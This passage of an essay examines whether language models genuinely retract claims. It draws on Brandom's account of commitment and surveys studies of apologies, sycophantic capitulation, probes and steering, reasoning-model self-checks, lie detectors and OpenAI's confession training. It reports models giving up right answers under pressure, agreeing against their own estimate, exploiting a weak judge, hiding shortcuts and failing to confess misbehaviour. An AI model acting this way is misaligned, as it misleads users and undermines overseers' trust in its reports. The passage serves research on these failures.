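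But then the parrot would be committed as soon as somebody chose to argue with it. Sparrow and Flenady stress that for Brandom recognition has to be mutual. A person may consider herself a good chess player, but whether she has that standing depends on players whose judgement she recognises. A speaker likewise gains authority for her claims partly by accepting that others may challenge them. Ben can treat the chatbot as answerable, but on this reading the chatbot must also recognise his authority to assess what it says.

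In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that when a person talks with a language model, only the person keeps score. The user decides whether an output is correct and what to do with it, and only humans are accountable. Fenoglio thinks that more capable models would not change this, because commitment depends on a speaker's position rather than ability. A committed speaker takes part in a practice of mutual assessment, where others can challenge her, sanction her and withdraw her entitlements. Evidence that a model can report on its own internal states therefore doesn't show that it has any commitments.

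A defender of chatbots can reply that they do some scorekeeping. A chatbot can object that Ben's latest claim contradicts an earlier one. In the debates that Robinson and colleagues ran, a component built on a language model maintained the players' commitment stores. On a functional reading of Brandom, keeping score just means responding in the right ways to changes in what people are committed and entitled to, regardless of what produces the responses. Arai and Tsugawa come close to this reading. They argue that Brandom's theory suits language models because it doesn't begin with intentions, and they connect the models' normative side with preference training. But they acknowledge serious tensions between his theory and the way models process language.

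However, much of their argument is about what sentences mean, and a sentence can be meaningful without committing the thing that displays it to what it says. A sign at a museum entrance can mean that the museum is closed on Mondays, but the museum is responsible for that claim, not the sign. Fenoglio could similarly say that a model can track commitments without holding any, just as an electronic scoreboard keeps track of a match without playing in it.

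Still, if being committed depends on a position among others, a system's inner workings cannot rule out commitment either. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put artificial systems in that position. Suppose the museum lets an AI assistant make entries in a staff record. Colleagues can challenge an entry, and the assistant must then defend or withdraw it. If it fails too often, it loses the right to make entries without review. When it challenges a colleague's entry, the colleague must also answer. This arrangement comes close to mutual assessment. Butlin and Viebahn would still ask whether losing that right is bad for the assistant. Under Brandom's idea of an internal sanction, the change in its standing could be a sufficient penalty, because here the assistant has a standing to lose.

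These readings of Brandom differ on whether "I was wrong" is a retraction. If Ben's treatment of the chatbot is enough to commit it, then the chatbot retracts its claim as soon as he crosses the claim off its score, even if it gave in only because he kept pressing. If commitment requires mutual recognition, and Fenoglio is right that chatbots are outside it, then Ben has only updated his own notes. On the functional reading, the chatbot itself must stop using the claim as a premise and revise what it had based on it, so a chatbot that says "I was wrong" and then proposes meeting at the museum on Monday has not fully taken its answer back.

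## Does a model change its claim when it apologises?

A chatbot that apologises for an answer and then repeats it has taken nothing back, even if we allow that it can make and withdraw claims. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) found many replies like this in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*. In one exchange, a model correctly said that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. When the user said this didn't seem correct, the model replied, "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error."

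Every conversation in the study had four turns: a question, the model's answer, a challenge and the model's reply. The 210 questions covered seven subjects, including health, law and history, and asked for a fact, an explanation or advice. The challenges were stock sentences of six kinds, which disputed the claim itself, its grounds, its fit with established knowledge, the model's competence, the model's right to give advice, or the safety of that advice. Each kind came in three strengths. A mild objection to a fact might be "I don't think that's quite right" and a strong one "That's completely false." Some objections suit only some questions, and leaving out the unsuitable pairings gave 2,310 scenarios. Alnasser and colleagues ran these on 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. They kept each model's first answer to a question fixed so that only the challenge varied.

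They coded four layers of each reply separately, and also noted whether it contained an explicit apology.

| Layer | What the coder decides | Result across all replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim outcome | Does the reply maintain, modify, abandon or replace the first claim? | 65.0% maintained, 18.4% modified, 15.1% abandoned, 1.5% replaced |
| Authority | Does the model keep authority over the matter, pass it to an outside expert or source, or yield to the user? | 75.0% kept it |
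| Social strategy | Does the reply accommodate the user, stay neutral or push back? | 85.1% accommodated, 2.3% pushed back |
| Evidence | Does the reply offer bare assertion, reasoning, a general appeal to authority or a named source? | 55.9% reasoning, 12.0% a named source |

The models apologised in 32.7% of replies. They kept the original claim in 58.7% of those replies and in 68.1% of replies without an apology. An apology therefore raised the chance of any change to the claim only from about 32% to 41%.

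The models also apologised more often when the user was harsher, in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges, 33.1% to medium ones and 42.4% to strong ones. Alnasser and colleagues found no matching rise in revised claims. The strong challenges contained no more evidence than the mild ones, so the extra apologies look like a response to the user's tone.

The models were often right to keep their claims. The claim-outcome code records whether a claim changed but not whether it was true, so Alnasser and colleagues checked the first answers to the fact questions separately. Two language models acting as judges rated about 96% of them correct. On those questions, a model that apologised and kept its claim had usually apologised for an error it hadn't made. Nobody coded the correctness of the explanations and advice, which often have no single right answer.

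Only 1.5% of replies fully corrected the claim by replacing it with another. Many of the abandoned claims were advice. For example, a model recommended painkillers such as ibuprofen for frequent migraines, then told the user to see a doctor when challenged. In health advice, 57.3% of replies deferred to someone else's authority in this way. Similarly, if Ana answered Ben's objection by telling him to ring the museum, she would no longer be vouching for what she said about Monday, but she wouldn't have said that she was wrong.

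Individual models varied widely around these averages. When Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B or Grok 4.1 apologised, it kept its claim more than 85% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B weakened or abandoned their claims in most of their apologies. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies and DeepSeek 7B in about 40%. More capable models weren't consistently more likely to keep their claims, so Alnasser and colleagues suspect the differences come from how each developer trained its models.

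The 58.7% is uncertain because it depends on how claim outcomes were labelled. A language model did the labelling, and Alnasser and colleagues compared its labels with a human expert's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.94 for apologies but only 0.52 for claim outcomes. Two human experts agreed on claim outcomes hardly better, at 0.54. Most of the experts' disagreements were about how far a claim had changed, which affects the 58.7% because even a slightly softened claim counts as modified rather than maintained.

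Agreement between the humans rose to 0.67 when they judged only whether the model had kept the claim in some form or dropped it. The main finding still holds on this simpler measure. The models dropped or replaced 16.6% of their claims and apologised in 32.7% of replies. Even if every dropped claim had come with an apology, the models would still have kept the claim, at least in a softened form, in about half of the replies where they apologised.

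Researchers can also mistake a retraction for a refusal to retract. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes an automatic check that searched each reply for the right answer. The check understated the capitulation rate by 18 percentage points for one model and 24 for the other, because a model often mentions the right answer while giving it up.

### Giving up the right answer

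The opposite failure is capitulation, which can cost the model a right answer.

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) was an early large test of this, covering 67,640 short conversations with ten models of the time. A model first answered a classification question, such as a multiple-choice question about science. A simulated user then asked "Are you sure?" or used one of four variants, such as claiming that a teacher had called the answer wrong. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 points.

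All ten models changed their wrong answers at a higher rate than their right ones. Accuracy still fell because most of the models started with more right answers than wrong ones, and because a model that drops one wrong answer to a multiple-choice question may choose another wrong one.

Apologies did not reliably indicate a changed answer here either. Claude 2 changed 56.5% of its answers but apologised in only 13.5% of conversations, while Cohere's Command-XL changed 14.7% of its answers and apologised in 43.0% of conversations.

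These models are long out of date, but the experiment left open why a model that sounds so sure of its first answer gives it up so easily, and later work took up that question. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found two opposing tendencies. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, which of two latitudes was right for a given city. Then they told it what another language model had answered and how accurate that model was. They had invented this other model, so they could set both as they liked. In half of the conditions Gemma could see its own first answer, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx".

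Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence, although the answer contained no new evidence. But Gemma wasn't just copying the answer it saw. When Kumaran and colleagues asked it a very easy question (which of two numbers is even?) and showed it a wrong answer as if it were its own, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time.

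Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues compared its confidence with that of an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes's rule. If the reasoner gives her answer a probability $p$ of being right, and an adviser who is right with probability $a$ picks the other option, her new probability should be

$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}$$

For example, someone who is 90% sure of an answer and hears disagreement from an adviser who is right 70% of the time should still be about 79% sure. When Gemma's answer was hidden from it, disagreement lowered its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as the rule implies, on average. When the answer was visible, the drop was about twice what the rule implies, after adjusting for the boost in confidence from seeing it. Agreement changed Gemma's confidence by roughly the right amount.

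On a question with two possible answers, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its opinion should change nothing. But when Gemma's own answer was hidden from it and such an adviser disagreed, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. GPT-4o also showed both tendencies.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven more recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, in about 760,000 conversations. A model may change its answer when asked again even if nobody objects, so they compared each conversation containing a challenge with an otherwise identical one that asked for the answer again without any objection.

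On 240 moral questions, the models most likely to change their verdict after one kind of objection were often not the most likely to after another. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently than when the user didn't object, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the verdict without offering another. For Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points after the opposite opinion and 22 points after the mild dispute. Opus 5 showed no increase after either.

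Small changes in wording also matter in other tests. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found that when an objection named an alternative answer, small models ended up with the user's answer 14 to 50 percentage points more often. We can't learn much from a single capitulation rate for a model unless we also know what the user said.

Moral questions have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, where they could check whether a change of answer was an improvement or a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to an objection by redoing the sum. It wrote out its working in 15% of replies when there was no objection, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections. Most of the replies with working under those four objections ended with the right answer. Sonnet gave up wrong answers far more often than right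 ones, and the gap was 51 percentage points when the user stated a fairly confident opinion. Under the same objection, Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without visible working, and it gave up right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

Sonnet's user offered no more of a reason than Haiku's did. But Sonnet found a reason by recalculating, much as Ana might go and read the museum's sign after Ben did no more than raise an eyebrow. The user's words alone therefore can't tell us whether a model has capitulated. We also need to know what the model did between the objection and the new answer. (Nine of the eleven models ran without their optional step-by-step reasoning, so some of them may do better in ordinary use.)

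### Where the habit comes from

Researchers usually treat capitulation as a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter their users at the expense of accuracy. A model could pick this up at several points in its training. It first learns to continue text written largely by people, who often give in and apologise to avoid conflict. Developers then usually train it on example conversations, a stage called instruction tuning, before the preference training described earlier.

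For several years, preference training was the main suspected cause of sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness. They described each pair by 23 features and used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Other things being equal, people somewhat preferred replies that matched the user's beliefs. Training on these preferences also rewarded truthful replies, so it did not reward agreement alone.

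Later work has weakened the case against preference training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three collections of human preferences, accounting for whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when challenged. OLMo 3 did so 78% of the time before instruction tuning, 61% after it and 64% after preference training. The other two models also started with high rates, which fell at both steps. Scores on two other tests, which measured agreement with users' opinions and flattering advice, generally rose, but mostly before preference training.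 Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

The models had only 3 to 8 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently. More seriously, much of the instruction-tuning material came from frontier models that had already gone through preference training, so human preferences may have shaped the small models through those examples. The high rates before instruction tuning are also hard to interpret. A model that has only learned to continue text often gives malformed replies, and it may change its answer because it is unstable rather than deferential.

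These tests measure agreement and lost answers, not apologies, so the source of the apologetic wording is less certain. Developers may have a commercial reason to keep it. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that ChatGPT's apologies were the strongest predictor that students would keep engaging. But these apologies often followed a student's complaint about an error, and students who complain may already be more inclined to continue.

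### What an admission tells the user

When a model takes back an answer, the chance that the answer was wrong depends on how often the model takes back wrong answers compared with right ones.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and a user challenges every answer. If the model takes back 60% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones, it takes back 120 wrong answers and 320 right ones, so only 27% of the answers it takes back are wrong. If it took back 5% of the right answers instead, or 40, then 75% of the answers it took back would be wrong. The table uses these invented figures and adds a model that takes back right and wrong answers at the same rate.

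| Wrong answers taken back | Right answers taken back | Chance that an answer was wrong if the model took it back | Chance that it was wrong if the model stood by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| 60% | 5% | 75% | 10% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, the user learns nothing from the admission about whether the answer was wrong. The answer had a 20% chance of being wrong before the challenge, and that chance stays the same whether or not the model says "I was wrong."

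The general rule is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds of error after an admission} = \text{odds of error before} \times \frac{\text{rate for wrong answers}}{\text{rate for right answers}}$$

When 20% of answers are wrong, right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one. The model must therefore be more than four times as likely to take back a wrong answer as a right one before an admission makes error more likely than not. A more accurate model needs a higher ratio. If only 4% of its answers were wrong, roughly as in Alnasser and colleagues' fact questions, the ratio would have to exceed 24. If that model took back 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, about two-thirds of the answers it took back would be right.

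In Laban and colleagues' data, GPT-4 first answered 88.4% of questions correctly, then changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones. By a rough calculation, 28% of the answers it changed had been wrong, compared with 12% of all its first answers. A change was therefore some evidence that the first answer was wrong, but that answer was still more likely to have been right.

Users often suggest an answer instead of just expressing doubt. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) compared how models respond to right and wrong suggestions. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, accepted every suggestion, so it corrected all its errors and gave up all its right answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 99.8% of right suggestions but gave up 47.6% of its right answers when the user suggested a wrong one. GPT-4o accepted fewer right suggestions (79.9%) but gave up only 8.3% of its right answers,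 so its changes of mind were better evidence of error.

A developer could stop a model from capitulating by making it stubborn, but the model might then ignore good reasons too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises this concern and separately measures two kinds of change: the loss of right answers when the user pushes back without new information, and the correction of wrong answers when the user supplies evidence.

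The calculation also depends on which answers users challenge. If Ben has read the museum's sign, he will object mainly when the chatbot is wrong, so most of the answers it takes back for him will have been wrong. But those retractions are reliable only because Ben knows what the sign says. If the chatbot gives way to everyone, its "I was wrong" adds nothing to what he already believed. Someone who misremembers the sign will get the same admission and is less likely to notice the mistake. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) makes the similar point that users who doubt a correct answer are the least equipped to see that the retraction is wrong.

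## Does anything change inside the model when it takes an answer back?

Two models can give up the same answer in the same words for different reasons. One may have computed that the answer is probably false, while the other may only have learned that apologies tend to follow objections. Researchers who can run a model themselves can inspect its *activations* as well as its text. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes at each point in the text before choosing the next piece. Researchers can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. Some researchers call a truth probe's output the model's *internal belief*, meaning its current estimate that the statement is true, but philosophers dispute whether it should be called a belief.

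### Answers that models take back unasked

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied models that take back an answer before anyone objects. They wanted wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong, so that ignorance would not explain a failure to retract.

Yang and Jia gave three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo2 7B) two kinds of question that models often get wrong. One kind asked for a person with a certain profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. The other named a celebrity's parent and asked for the child, which is hard because models recall the parents of famous people more easily than the famous children of obscure ones. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton" to the New York question, they asked it separately where she was born. They kept the wrong answer only if the model's reply contradicted it.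 Then they put the original question and the wrong answer back into the context and let the model continue.

The models took back between 1.5% and 26% of these wrong answers, depending on the model and the kind of question. They were usually right when they took an answer back, since 77% to 99% of those answers were wrong.

Yang and Jia used a loose definition of taking an answer back. They had a larger model judge the continuations and instructed it to count any remark that revealed a conflict with the question. One example they gave it was "Guus Hiddink, born in Melbourne", in answer to a question that asked for a football manager born in Sydney. This is closer to Ana's bare concession than to her retraction, because it leaves the name as the answer. The models may therefore have taken back even fewer answers in the strict sense.

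The rates also depended on small details of wording. With Yang and Jia's original phrasing of the birthplace questions, Llama took back 26% of its wrong answers. It took back 46% when the question began "Can you name" and 6% when it ended "Just name one." Adding the word "is" after the answer, so that the model had to continue the sentence, raised the rate to 57%. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion weights, took back 53% without the added "is".

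To find out why the models so often fail to retract wrong answers, Yang and Jia trained probes on the models' activations at the end of 2,400 short answers to unrelated quiz and science questions. Half the answers were right and half were wrong, and none of the training data involved a retraction. They then applied the probes to the models' own answers about politicians and celebrities. If the activations had reflected errors that the models didn't mention, the probes should have given the wrong answers low scores. The probes were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they were much better at predicting which answers a model would later retract.

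Yang and Jia conclude that the models usually stand by a wrong answer because they rate it as correct at that moment, even though they would contradict it if asked separately. People do something similar. Ana might recommend her favourite museum for Monday, and only remember that it's shut that day when Ben asks which day it closes. Uncertainty alone doesn't explain the retractions. For example, the variation in a model's answers over five attempts predicted retractions hardly better than chance.

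### Pushing the estimate up or down

A probe that predicts retraction might be picking up something that merely accompanies it. Yang and Jia therefore used *steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. A model processes text in a stack of layers. For each layer $l$, they averaged the activations after right answers and after wrong answers in the quiz data, and took the difference:

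$$v_l = h_l^{+} - h_l^{-}$$

They then added or subtracted a multiple of $v_l$ at the last piece of a new answer. Adding it pushes the model towards treating the answer as correct, and subtracting it pushes the model towards treating it as incorrect. They didn't change the activations for anything after the answer.

Pushing towards "incorrect" made the models take back more than 70% of all answers, and pushing towards "correct" made them take back almost none. The table shows the results for Llama on the birthplace questions, where half the answers were right. The last column follows from the other figures Yang and Jia report.

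| Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong answers taken back | Right answers taken back |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26% | 3% |
| Steered towards "incorrect" | 93% | 87% |
| Steered towards "correct" | 1% | 0% |
| After extra training | 85% | 24% |

The direction came from data without retractions, so this is good evidence that the estimate helps to cause retraction. But the steered model also retracted nearly all of its right answers, so Ben could have learned almost nothing from its admissions about whether an answer was wrong.

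The estimate affects retraction in two ways, one of which is by changing whether the model stops writing after its answer. Without steering, Llama ended its sentence or its reply immediately after the answer in 74% of cases. Steering towards "correct" raised this to 99%, and steering towards "incorrect" cut it to 0.2%. A model that keeps writing tends to add details such as the person's birthplace. Once "born in Chicago" is in the text, its conflict with "born in New York City" is available to the next step of the computation.

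The other way is through *attention*, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier parts of the text as it computes later ones. Attention weights set how much the model takes from each earlier position, and value vectors carry what it takes. Yang and Jia copied one or the other from a steered Llama into an unsteered one, adding "is" so that the model couldn't just stop. With the weights copied, the model took back 59% of its wrong answers, up from 57%. With the value vectors copied, it took back 98%, about as many as under full steering. Steering therefore seems to work mainly by changing how the model represents the answer for later use. On the celebrity questions, though, copying the value vectors raised the share only from 14% to 56%, compared with 82% under full steering.

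Yang and Jia also trained the models to add "is the correct answer" after right answers and "is not the correct answer" after wrong ones. After training, the old steering direction still controlled the retractions, and the old probes separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. Yang and Jia infer that the training improved the estimate itself, rather than just teaching the models a formula. On the birthplace questions, Llama retracted far more of its wrong answers after training, but also 24% of its right ones, so each retraction was weaker evidence of a mistake. On the celebrity questions, it retracted more of its wrong answers and its retractions became more reliable.

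Some evidence suggests that the direction also matters in arithmetic. On 188 problems that Llama had got wrong, Yang and Jia steered the model towards "incorrect" around the first mistake. In their table, it then reached the right answer in 38% of cases. Steering towards "correct" also led to the right answer in 18%, perhaps because any disturbance gives the model another chance. The difference of 20 percentage points is therefore a fairer measure of the direction's effect than the 38%.

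These experiments do not show that the model's estimate of an answer changes when it retracts it. The probe uses activations from the end of the answer, before the model writes anything else, and in models of this kind later text cannot alter earlier activations. The model already rated the retracted answers low as it finished producing them, much as a person might say a name and immediately realize it is wrong. Under the definition by Icard and colleagues, a speaker retracts a claim that she no longer believes, but these experiments do not show that the model ever rated the retracted answers higher. They also did not include anyone objecting to an answer, so an apology to a dissatisfied user may arise in some other way.

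### Is the estimate a belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early methods of reading beliefs from activations and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) revisits these results and reports that one kind of probe was more than 80% accurate on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even if they had trained it on other negated sentences. A probe that fails when a "not" is added is probably reading something other than belief.

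The difficulty goes beyond negation because researchers have to train probes on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth. The sentence about Paris is true, but it is also easy to verify online and widely believed in the West. High accuracy doesn't show which of these properties the probe detects. In Yang and Jia's training data, a language model wrote the wrong answers, so their probes may have learned partly what such answers look like.

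Herrmann and Levinstein don't conclude that models lack beliefs. They think a model might track the truth because this helps it predict text, just as people track the truth in many matters even though evolution selected them for reproducing rather than for being right. In their view, critics who say a language model can't know anything because it only predicts the next word confuse what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument that models can't represent the world because they are "stochastic parrots", trained only to predict words.

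Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it gives matching verdicts on rephrased, negated and combined sentences.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in working out what to say.

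Yang and Jia's estimate does well on use, because steering it changes what the models say next. It also does fairly well on uniformity, since probes trained on quiz questions also worked on birthplaces and celebrities. But it does poorly on accuracy, because it often indicates that a wrong answer is correct even when the model can recognize the error in another conversation.

Yang and Jia take this to mean that the model briefly has a false belief. The probe may instead be detecting something like readiness to stand by an answer. Its ability to predict retraction would then be unsurprising, because being ready to stand by an answer is nearly the same as not retracting it. The probe was trained on right and wrong answers, not on retractions, which favours Yang and Jia's reading. But correctness and readiness to stand by an answer may be correlated in the activations, in which case the probe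 could have picked up either.

Another of their results makes it harder to choose. A separate probe, which Yang and Jia trained on Llama's own right and wrong answers, distinguished them with 82% accuracy. The activations therefore contained a good deal of information about the errors that the supposed belief did not reflect. (Some of the right answers in their tests came from an answer key and not from the model, so the separate probe may have learned partly to recognise answers that the model wouldn't have chosen.)

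For retraction, the most useful standard would cover how beliefs change. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model should update its beliefs by Bayes's rule during a conversation, as Kumaran and colleagues' ideal reasoner does. If a probe rates "open on Mondays" lower after Ben objects, the model might be responding reasonably to his evidence or overreacting to his tone, and the four standards do not distinguish between the two.

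Cooney's more recent *Did you lie?* (2026) adds to the reasons for caution, concluding that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe. Cooney built 13 models with hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and confirmed these beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Activation-based lie detectors had worked better on more capable models when a prompt induced the lying, but they did much worse on these 13. A detector that read the written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, but this was partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in such reasoning. The steering result still shows that a certain direction controls retraction in the models it was tested on, whatever we call that direction.

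### "Wait, that's not right"

Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which write out their steps at length, in what is called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. These models often take things back along the way with remarks such as "Wait, no", so a reader might think they catch most of their mistakes this way.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, checked how often such second thoughts change the answer. They collected 3,427 workings from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another model to mark every place a possible answer appeared. They counted the text between one possible answer and the next as a reflection. More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong. Usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Reflections made up 17% to 48% of the models' text but improved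 accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures make self-correction look rarer than it is. A reflection on a right answer has nothing to correct, and models reflect most on easy problems, where the first answer is usually right. If a model gets 70% of its first answers right and 73% of its final ones, it has fixed one in ten of its mistakes, after subtracting any right answers it spoiled, which is modest but not negligible. Kang and colleagues also counted only changes made after the first complete answer, so they left out cases where a model noticed a mistake partway through its working and gave a better first answer as a result.

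Reflections may be more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two models on workings that they had cut off at different points, from the first answer to the sixth. Models trained on the longest workings were 4.05 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 points of this gain came from better first answers. The longer workings hardly improved the models' ability to take back a wrong answer.

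Even when a model writes a correct check, it may not use it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured how much each step in a working affects the final answer. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how far the probability of its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step was needed, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too, to see whether the step could lead to the answer without their support. The score for a step $s$ is the average size of the two effects:

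$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}(s)| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}(s)|\big)$$

Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if altering it moved the probability by no more than half a percentage point on average (a score of at most 0.005). On a standard set of mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large recent model, were decorative, compared with nearly 60% for the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its own work.

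In one test, Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers that came before a check but left the check itself correct. Sometimes the model used the check to recover the right answer, and sometimes it ignored the check and gave the wrong one. The researchers then steered the activations for ignored checks along a direction that separates steps that influence the answer from decorative ones. At best, this made the models recover the right answer in about 51% of these cases. So whether a model used a correct check depended on something in its activations that a reader can't see.

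The test is rough, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. It covers mainly mathematics and may miss some of the ways a step affects the answer. A low score also doesn't mean that a check was fake. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has still checked it, even though the second sum changed nothing.

A "wait, no" in the working comes before the model has given the user an answer, so it withdraws nothing that the user has relied on. It is more like Ana correcting the opening hours in her own diary. The diary is useful only if she goes by the corrected entry, and Zhao and colleagues show that a model sometimes doesn't follow its own corrections.

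### Giving in while knowing better

When a model gives in to a user, the objection may have changed its estimate, perhaps too easily. Or its estimate may have stayed the same, but the model said something else. That would be like Ana saying "Fine, I take it back" while still thinking the museum is open.

Researchers looking for such cases have to rule out ignorance, since a model that doesn't know the answer may reasonably take the user's word for it. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) therefore reserves the term sycophancy for agreement with a claim that the model knows to be false. Its test uses only facts that the smallest language model in the study judged correctly. The larger models probably know these facts too, though there may be exceptions.

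*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models which answered accurately on their own agreed with users who stated a contrary opinion. Whether the user claimed to be an expert made little difference. It should have mattered if the models were weighing evidence, since an expert's opinion is normally better evidence than a beginner's. But this doesn't show that the models' internal estimates of the right answer stayed the same, because a model could also become convinced for a bad reason. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest this happens in Gemma, whose confidence in its answer fell too far when another model disagreed.

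Activations give a mixed picture. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) trained probes on several small reasoning models while they worked through questions for which the user had suggested a wrong answer. At the end of each sentence, the probes estimated

$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct answer})}{P(\text{user's answer})}$$

which falls as the model leans towards the user. The study also compared what could be predicted from the activations with what could be predicted from the words alone. In one Llama model the activations had an advantage of 15.2%, so its giving in seemed to involve an internal shift that the text didn't reveal. In a Falcon model giving in may have been mainly a matter of wording, unless the shift took place somewhere the probes didn't look.

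The Llama result is evidence against the simple view that the model's leaning towards the truth stays fixed and only what it says changes, but it doesn't refute that view. The ratio measures which answer the model is heading towards, and a person who has decided to humour someone is also heading towards that person's answer. To tell whether the leaning itself changes, researchers would have to track a separate estimate of truth, like the one Yang and Jia used, before and after the user's objection.

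*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) studies the same problem without looking inside the model. It attributes the same false claim either to the user or to some other source. If a model accepts the claim equally often from both, at least part of what looks like deference to the user is a general tendency to go along with whatever is in the context. The study also varies whether the user can see the model's answer. A model that agrees only to please the user, without being persuaded, should agree less often when the user won't see its answer.

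Researchers have also looked for a direction that controls whether a model gives in. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared three ways of constructing one. The most effective used pairs of replies in which the model either apologised for its mistake and switched its answer, or disagreed and kept it. Leaving out the short phrases of apology and disagreement gave a weaker direction. This suggests that apologetic wording is linked in some way inside the model to abandoning the answer, even though models often produce one without the other. But the training pairs always joined the two, so the direction may mix both. We also can't infer from its success whether the model's estimate of the truth changed, since a push towards yielding would produce the same switch whether or not the model had been persuaded.

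### Confession without withdrawal

Developers can also train a model to report its own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, the developer can ask it for a *confession*, a separate report on that answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any doubts or difficult judgements.

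Training on the main answer rewards many things, including correctness, style and helpfulness, and a model may score well by hiding a shortcut. OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty, which a separate reward model judged by completeness and accuracy. That score did not affect the reward for the main answer. OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2026) compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward, and keep whatever it gained from the misbehaviour.

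In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had tried to alternate the lengths and failed.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all cases, so unless the model misbehaved every time, it must have failed to confess to more than 4.4% of its actual misbehaviour. In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool. The main answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the judge, but the confessions became more accurate, even though a similarly weak judge scored them. OpenAI thinks this is because telling the truth is generally easier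 than inventing a coherent story that convinces a judge.

That may change. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a critical forum post, points out that when a model reports "this is fine", checking the report is as hard as checking the original answer. The reward then depends on a judge who may not be able to tell an honest report from a false one. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says its experiments were small.

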